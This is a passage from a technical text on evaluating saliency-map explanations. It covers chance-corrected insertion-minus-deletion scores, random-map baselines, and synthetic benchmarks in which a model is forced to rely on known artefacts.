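Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score puts chance at zero without any simulation. Inserting a random 30 per cent of an image leaves the model with a random 30 per cent, and so does deleting a random 70 per cent. Over a full range of steps, a random map therefore has the same expected insertion and deletion scores, whatever the model or the replacement value. The difference also equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, because removing the lowest-ranked parts first leaves the same parts as inserting the highest-ranked ones.

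Trędowicz and colleagues used this difference as the perturbation score for video in their study of READ. The table shows their results for the small network when methods ranked the patches within each frame.

| Insertion minus deletion | Something-Something | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre map | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
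| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |

The random row is slightly below zero, probably because of the choice of steps. The study inserted and deleted 1/16 to 14/16 of the patches, so the network saw 1/16 to 14/16 of each frame during insertion but 2/16 to 15/16 during deletion. If the score is a plain average over the steps, the outputs at the shared fractions cancel, and the expected difference between insertion and deletion is −1/14 of the gap between the output with 15/16 visible and the output with 1/16 visible. A gap of 0.4 in the predicted probability would give −0.029. Adding the missing steps would bring the expected random score to zero.

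The centre map again does well on Something-Something, a dataset of videos of people handling objects. Its lead over random there is 0.132, which is 56 per cent of the lead for integrated gradients. On COIN the share is 15 per cent. Removing the middle of the frame does lower the network's output on the Something-Something videos, so the centre map's high score there is correct. But a method could get the same score without distinguishing one clip from another, so the centre map belongs in this table too.

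The study doesn't report the best possible difference, so its scores can't be fully corrected. Methods can still be compared by ratio, because the best possible difference cancels when one corrected score is divided by another. On Something-Something, READ's lead over random is 82 per cent of MambaLRP's.

An evaluator has to search directly for the ideal difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because a single ranking may not achieve the best value of both. In the OR model, the two best values differ by 0.275, but no single ranking achieves a difference above 0.20. The beam search above still works if each step adds the output with only the chosen parts present and subtracts the output with those parts missing.

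The method of removal also affects this score. Trędowicz and colleagues either replaced patches with the clip's average colour or dropped them from the sequence, which their network allows. READ gives less weight to places where the network's layers disagree about the evidence. Weakening that rule improved the score on Something-Something when they ranked all patches of a clip together and used the average colour (a standardised difference of +6.4), but worsened it when they dropped the patches (−4.1). Picard and colleagues also tested SRG, an earlier combined score intended to make rankings less dependent on the replacement value, and found that some of the dependence remained.

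The difference between insertion and deletion scores averages zero for a random map, so it can expose weak results even in papers that don't include one. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports both scores on three image datasets, replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
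|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.041 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.154 | −0.016 |
| Integrated gradients, black starting image | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients, average of 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.368 |

Deconvolution scores much better than ordinary integrated gradients on deletion, but its difference is negative, which means that the network does slightly worse with only the pixels deconvolution ranks highest than without them. Its maps also barely changed with the class they were supposed to explain. The first two rows are averages over ResNet-50 only, while the other two also include a vision transformer, so small differences between the two pairs of rows mean little.

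### Scores that reward random maps

A random map is a sensible zero point for a perturbation score. Klotz and colleagues included a random map in their comparison of five saliency methods on three remote-sensing datasets. One of their scores, IROF, removes whole segments of the image in order of importance and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The published tables orient every score so that higher is better.

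| IROF | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion, corrected with an ideal of 1 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Occlusion has its highest raw score on DeepGlobe, but random maps also score highest there. After correction, its score is highest on Five Billion Pixels. An ideal of 1 would require the model's confidence to collapse immediately, so the true ideal is lower and all three corrected scores are probably too low.

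The same procedure fails for two other scores in the benchmark. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the evaluator adds a little noise to the image. Random Logit compares the maps for two classes and gives a better score when they differ.

| | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, random map | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Average sensitivity, best saliency method | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
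| Random Logit, random map | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Random Logit, best saliency method | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The random map scores better in five of the six comparisons. Using it as the zero point for Random Logit on DeepGlobe would give Grad-CAM a corrected score of −4.7 and layer-wise relevance propagation −25. These numbers carry no information about the maps, because the formula divides by 0.03, the difference between the random map's score and a perfect score.

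Random maps can score well on Random Logit because two independent draws of noise have nothing in common, so they look like maps that respond strongly to the class. This happens only if the evaluator draws new noise for each class. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept one fixed random map per clip in a similar test, it got the worst possible score, a correlation of 1.00 between classes.

The result for average sensitivity is less settled. Klotz and colleagues argue that uniform noise changes little on average when an image has many pixels. Stassin and colleagues found the opposite. Random maps ranked near the bottom, and the centred blob ranked at the top because it never changes. Scale may explain part of the conflict. The formula divides the change in the map by the size of the image, not by the size of the map, so halving every attribution halves the measured change unless the evaluator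 normalises the maps first.

Neither score has a clear ideal to correct towards, because uninformative maps can score perfectly. A map that always shows the same blob is perfectly stable, and one made of newly drawn noise each time is perfectly sensitive to the class. A faithful map may also rightly get a middling score on Random Logit, because two classes can share evidence. Klotz and colleagues give the example of ships and sea, which usually appear together.

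Some randomisation tests avoid the problem by comparing maps on a property that gives noise no advantage. One test in the same benchmark measures how much a map's complexity rises when random weights replace the network's own. Noise is equally complex with either set of weights, so its expected rise is zero. Random maps scored between 0.17 and 0.36 on this test, and the best method on each dataset scored between 0.66 and 0.69.

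Average sensitivity and Random Logit work better as separate checks than as scores to correct, with both random noise and a fixed blob included in the table for comparison. A perturbation score can then detect failures that these checks miss. For example, noise drawn anew for each map passes Random Logit, but its expected insertion-minus-deletion score is zero.

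## Checking that the marked region is what the model used

A map with a corrected localisation score of 1 is a good explanation only if the model relied on the target region and nothing else. Researchers call a map faithful if it shows what the model relied on, and a map can agree with an annotation without being faithful.

Suppose a dog covers 20 per cent of a photograph, and the classifier takes 30 per cent of its evidence from the dog and 70 per cent from the lawn. A faithful map puts 30 per cent of its attribution on the dog, so its corrected energy score is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.13. A map that outlines the dog regardless of what the classifier used might put 95 per cent there and score 0.94. A low score can therefore come from a bad map or from a model that uses the background, and a high score doesn't show that the map is faithful, because the method may outline objects whatever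 the model does.

Smaller errors remain even when the model does use the object. A box usually includes some background, and highlighting that background raises a map's score. If the dog fills 60 per cent of a box with ρ = 0.30, a map spread evenly over the box has a perfect energy score against the box, but its corrected score against the dog's exact outline is only 0.51. The model may also use just part of the object. If it relies on the head, which makes up a quarter of the dog, a faithful map still has an energy score of 1. But the rest of the dog ties with the background, so the map's AUROC is 0.625 and its corrected AUROC is 0.25.

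### Evidence of both failures

Medical images often contain useful evidence outside the marked region. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of the Cheng brain tumour dataset, where earlier work showed that a classifier can predict tumour type from information outside the tumour.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect something similar in another set of brain scans. Their method's median size-weighted energy score was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas. Tumour size doesn't explain the gap, since the best possible score for an average-sized tumour is higher for gliomas (about 26) than for meningiomas (about 21). Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and make it swell, so the classifier may be using signs that lie outside the glioma masks. An evaluator could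 test this conjecture by hiding the tissue around the tumours from the classifier.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, demonstrated the opposite failure. They added a picture of a dog to scene photographs and adjusted its pixels until its presence barely changed the network's output. In over 80 per cent of the images, most saliency methods still gave that region much more attribution when the dog was there. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM were the exceptions. An evaluation that used the dog as the target region would have given the other methods higher scores for highlighting something with almost no effect on the output.

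### Making the model use the region

An ideal score of 1 is justified if the model can only have used the target region. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created such models by changing the training data in two steps:

1. They took photographs of two bird species and decided each image's label by the equivalent of a coin flip, so that nothing in the original photographs was related to the labels.
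2. They added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive, and left the other images unchanged.

A classifier that ignores the artefact will be right half the time on average. On a test set of 200 images, its chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a classifier that accurate must be using the artefact.

The target region has to include every place where an artefact could appear, even on images that don't have one. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so attribution to that edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the union of all such places as the target, and criticised earlier benchmarks for leaving some of them out.

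They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and one of five artefacts: blurring away from the centre, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. The main analysis used the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. The score was the share of absolute attribution inside the target, which is the energy score with absolute values instead of positive ones.

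They plotted this share against ρ, with a diagonal line for random maps and a horizontal line at 1 for ideal ones. The correction formula divides a point's height above the diagonal by the vertical distance between the two lines at that ρ.

None of the five saliency methods was consistently near the ideal line. SHAP did best. It approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. On average, SHAP put 69 per cent of its attribution on targets that covered 40 per cent of the image, which gives a corrected score of (0.69 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.48. The other methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides segments of the image and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would keep its corrected score below 1 on narrow stripes, regardless of what the network used.

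Results varied widely between artefacts. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, probably because the network detects watermarks and predicts the negative class when there is none. A map can therefore mislead people about why the network made a negative prediction.

The ideal of 1 is slightly strict, because the bird may still influence some outputs of a network with 95 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues argue that this influence is small, and it is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 0.31.

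### Accuracy, visibility and mixed evidence

Zhou and colleagues also scored the networks partway through training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must rely more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of attribution should rise too. The share rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artefact.

Another test varied how visible the artefact was while keeping the target region fixed. The watermark's font size, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP again did better on more visible watermarks, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. This limits how useful the maps are for finding hidden artefacts, since people can often spot the obvious ones without a map.

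A further 120 networks learned from labels that were only partly random. Each label kept its original value with probability r, from 0.5 to 1, so for r above 0.5 the bird also carried some information. The ideal share for the artefact then becomes a range, which Zhou and colleagues derived using Shapley values. For a perfectly accurate network, the calculation has three steps:

1. Without any information, accuracy is 0.5. Adding the artefact first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.5.
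2. With the bird alone, accuracy is at most r. Adding the artefact second therefore gains at least 1 − r.
3. The artefact's Shapley value is the average of these two gains. Dividing it by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r.

At r = 0.8, any share from 0.7 to 1 is consistent with the Shapley values. Suppose a map puts 0.7 of its attribution on an artefact with ρ = 0.4. Its corrected score is 0.5 if the ideal share is 1, but 1 if the ideal share is 0.7. Ordinary photographs pose the same problem, because both objects and backgrounds can predict the label, and nobody knows the range of ideal shares.

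Most methods did not track this range. SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected, but only for watermarks. Plain gradients also tracked the range for watermarks, but only on images that contained one.

### The same test on text

Zhou and colleagues applied the design to beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism reached over 97 per cent accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, a corrected score of 0.01. Over 11 training runs, their average share was 10.3 per cent, which corrects to 0.03.

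In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were irrelevant. On average, the relevant articles received 12.0 per cent of the attention and words that were not articles received 75.4 per cent, which leaves 12.6 per cent for the irrelevant articles. The attention weights therefore did not distinguish between the two kinds of article, even though the network's predictions did.

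Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone did better. When every article matched the label, nearly all of these models selected articles about as well as their word budgets allowed. In the harder version, they still selected almost only articles, though some of these were irrelevant.

### Other benchmarks with known evidence

High accuracy doesn't always show which evidence a model used. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about synthetic data in general, and a benchmark of dogs and birds illustrates it. The benchmark gave each animal its own kind of background and treated the background as the only correct target. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, and both together.

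In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes shared the same set of backgrounds, so the background could not help a network predict the class. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy.

They then tested which metrics that need no target region agree with the known evidence. They ran ten saliency methods, measured each map's cosine similarity to the shape's mask, and correlated this similarity with each metric. Average Drop had the lowest correlation. This widely used metric multiplies the image by the map and measures the loss of confidence, so a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score.

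An uninformative map can also easily score well on ADCC, a metric that combines Average Drop with measures of the map's compactness and stability. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real saliency methods. This map scored low on ROAD, a version of insertion minus deletion.

The paper's own metric, ARCC, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, had the highest correlation. On a second dataset, FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well. Part of ARCC's lead on the shapes may come from the choice of cosine similarity, because cosine similarity and ARCC both depend on the sizes of the attributions, while ROAD uses only their order.

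Cosine similarity also needs correcting for chance before it can be used to compare shapes of different sizes, because a uniform map scores √ρ, which is 0.1 for a shape covering 1 per cent of the image and 0.3 for one covering 9 per cent. The mask assumes that the network uses the whole shape, but one corner might be enough to rule out a circle.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence a particular model's prediction. They measured the second kind directly on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A part's true importance is the drop in the model's output when the evaluator replaces that part with the background behind it. The training data included birds with missing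 parts, so the altered images resembled ones the model had trained on.

The birds were turned into silhouettes, and six saliency methods were scored on a ResNet-50. The last column of the table shows how closely a map matches the true importance of the parts, with 1 as the ideal.

| | AUROC | Corrected AUROC | Similarity to true importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.86 | 0.293 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.342 |
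| RISE | 0.573 | 0.15 | 0.343 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.555 | 0.11 | 0.380 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.02 | 0.380 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.378 |

LIME has the highest AUROC and the lowest similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. The maps from these two methods therefore stay on the bird even when they give its parts the wrong importance. The similarity scores varied a lot between images, so the order in the last column is uncertain, but no method scored close to 1.

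True importance still depends on how the evaluator defines it. In a test on tabular data, plain gradients reached a similarity of 0.98 to the true importance, but that was defined as the change in output when one feature fell by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Removing parts one at a time also gives zero importance to both parts when either can replace the other, as in the OR model.

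Some researchers avoid trained models. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that ground truth from synthetic data is reliable only when paired with a handcrafted model, because a trained one may be imperfect. In one experiment, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula that outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The object is then exactly the evidence the formula uses, but this setup can't test methods that need a network's internal layers.

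*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) trained networks whose structure guarantees that half of each image is irrelevant. One half sets the direction of an output arrow, and the other sets only its length, which the final step discards. A map scores 0.5 by chance and 1 if all its attribution is on the relevant half. Grad-CAM applied to the raw outputs scored 0.498 for directions in a plane and 0.281 for directions in space. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.00 and −0.44. A version of Grad-CAM that ignored the arrow's length scored at least 0.9996.

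These failures may be much smaller in ordinary networks. The two halves of the image passed through separate branches. When a single network processed both halves, the two versions of Grad-CAM differed by at most 0.007. So a handcrafted structure makes it certain which region the model used, but can make the test less realistic.

### Checks on ordinary data

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues defend localisation scores as a complement to perturbation scores, which use images unlike the training data. They suggest that low localisation scores across a validation set can reveal that a classifier is accurate only because it exploits context. In a clinic, a map that falls far from any relevant tissue is a reason to review the case. In both uses, the target region marks where the evidence should be, so a mismatch between the map and the region is informative. But to rank saliency methods, an evaluator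 first needs to know whether the model used the region.

The most direct check is to remove the target, then the background, and see whether the prediction stays the same. Yang and Kim did this with objects pasted onto scenes. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, using the same images, with ten object classes and ten scene classes.

| Accuracy, per cent | Full image | Object removed | Background removed |
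|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1 | 9.7 | 93.1 |
| Scene network | 94.0 | 95.5 | 9.8 |

The object's mask is the right target for the first network but not for the second, even though the images and masks are identical. The prediction may also stay the same after either removal, in which case the object and the background are each sufficient and the check can't show which one the model used. If it changes after either removal, the model needs both. An ideal score of 1 is justified only for images where the prediction stays the same when the background is removed but changes when the object is removed. An evaluator can report the share of such images and give their corrected scores separately.

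Removing an object, such as a dog, can leave a hole whose outline still shows what the object was. A rectangular patch hides the outline but also covers some background. Yang and Kim avoided the hole by restoring the original scene, but when they removed a background, they had to fill it with grey. Zhou and colleagues object that such images are unlike the training data.

Adding noise is a milder version of the same check. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained with a reward for saliency-map alignment. Such training could make the maps match marked regions better without changing what the model uses. Compared with the base model, the trained model lost more accuracy when noise was added to the foreground and less when it was added to the background. This suggests that the model came to rely more on the foreground.

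The other two checks are randomising the model's weights and reporting a perturbation score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did both on brain scans. The pointing scores below are their published averages corrected for chance, using the average tumour area of 3.3 per cent as the chance level. The middle column shows the correlation between the original maps and those produced after randomising the network's final classification layer.

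| | Corrected pointing score | Correlation after randomising | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| HiResCAM | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Layer-CAM has the best pointing score of the existing methods, but its maps hardly change when the network can no longer classify anything. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly follow the structure of the image. However, the earlier layers kept their trained weights in this test, and randomising them as well lowered Layer-CAM's correlation to about 0.55. Its maps therefore seem to reflect features the network had learned, but not which of them it used for the diagnosis.

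Using two layers instead of one in SVD-Fusion CAM raises the corrected pointing score from 0.23 to 0.41 but lowers the perturbation score, insertion minus deletion, from 0.39 to 0.34. The whole loss comes from deletion. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute it to the finer maps, which lead the deletion test to remove scattered pixels instead of a compact patch, and they trust deletion less on medical scans. Still, the improvement in pointing is not evidence that the two-layer maps are more faithful.

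Zhou and colleagues also recommend testing the saliency method before analysing the real model. The evaluator trains a separate model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks that the method highlights that feature. A method that passes may still produce incorrect maps of the real model, but Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones too.
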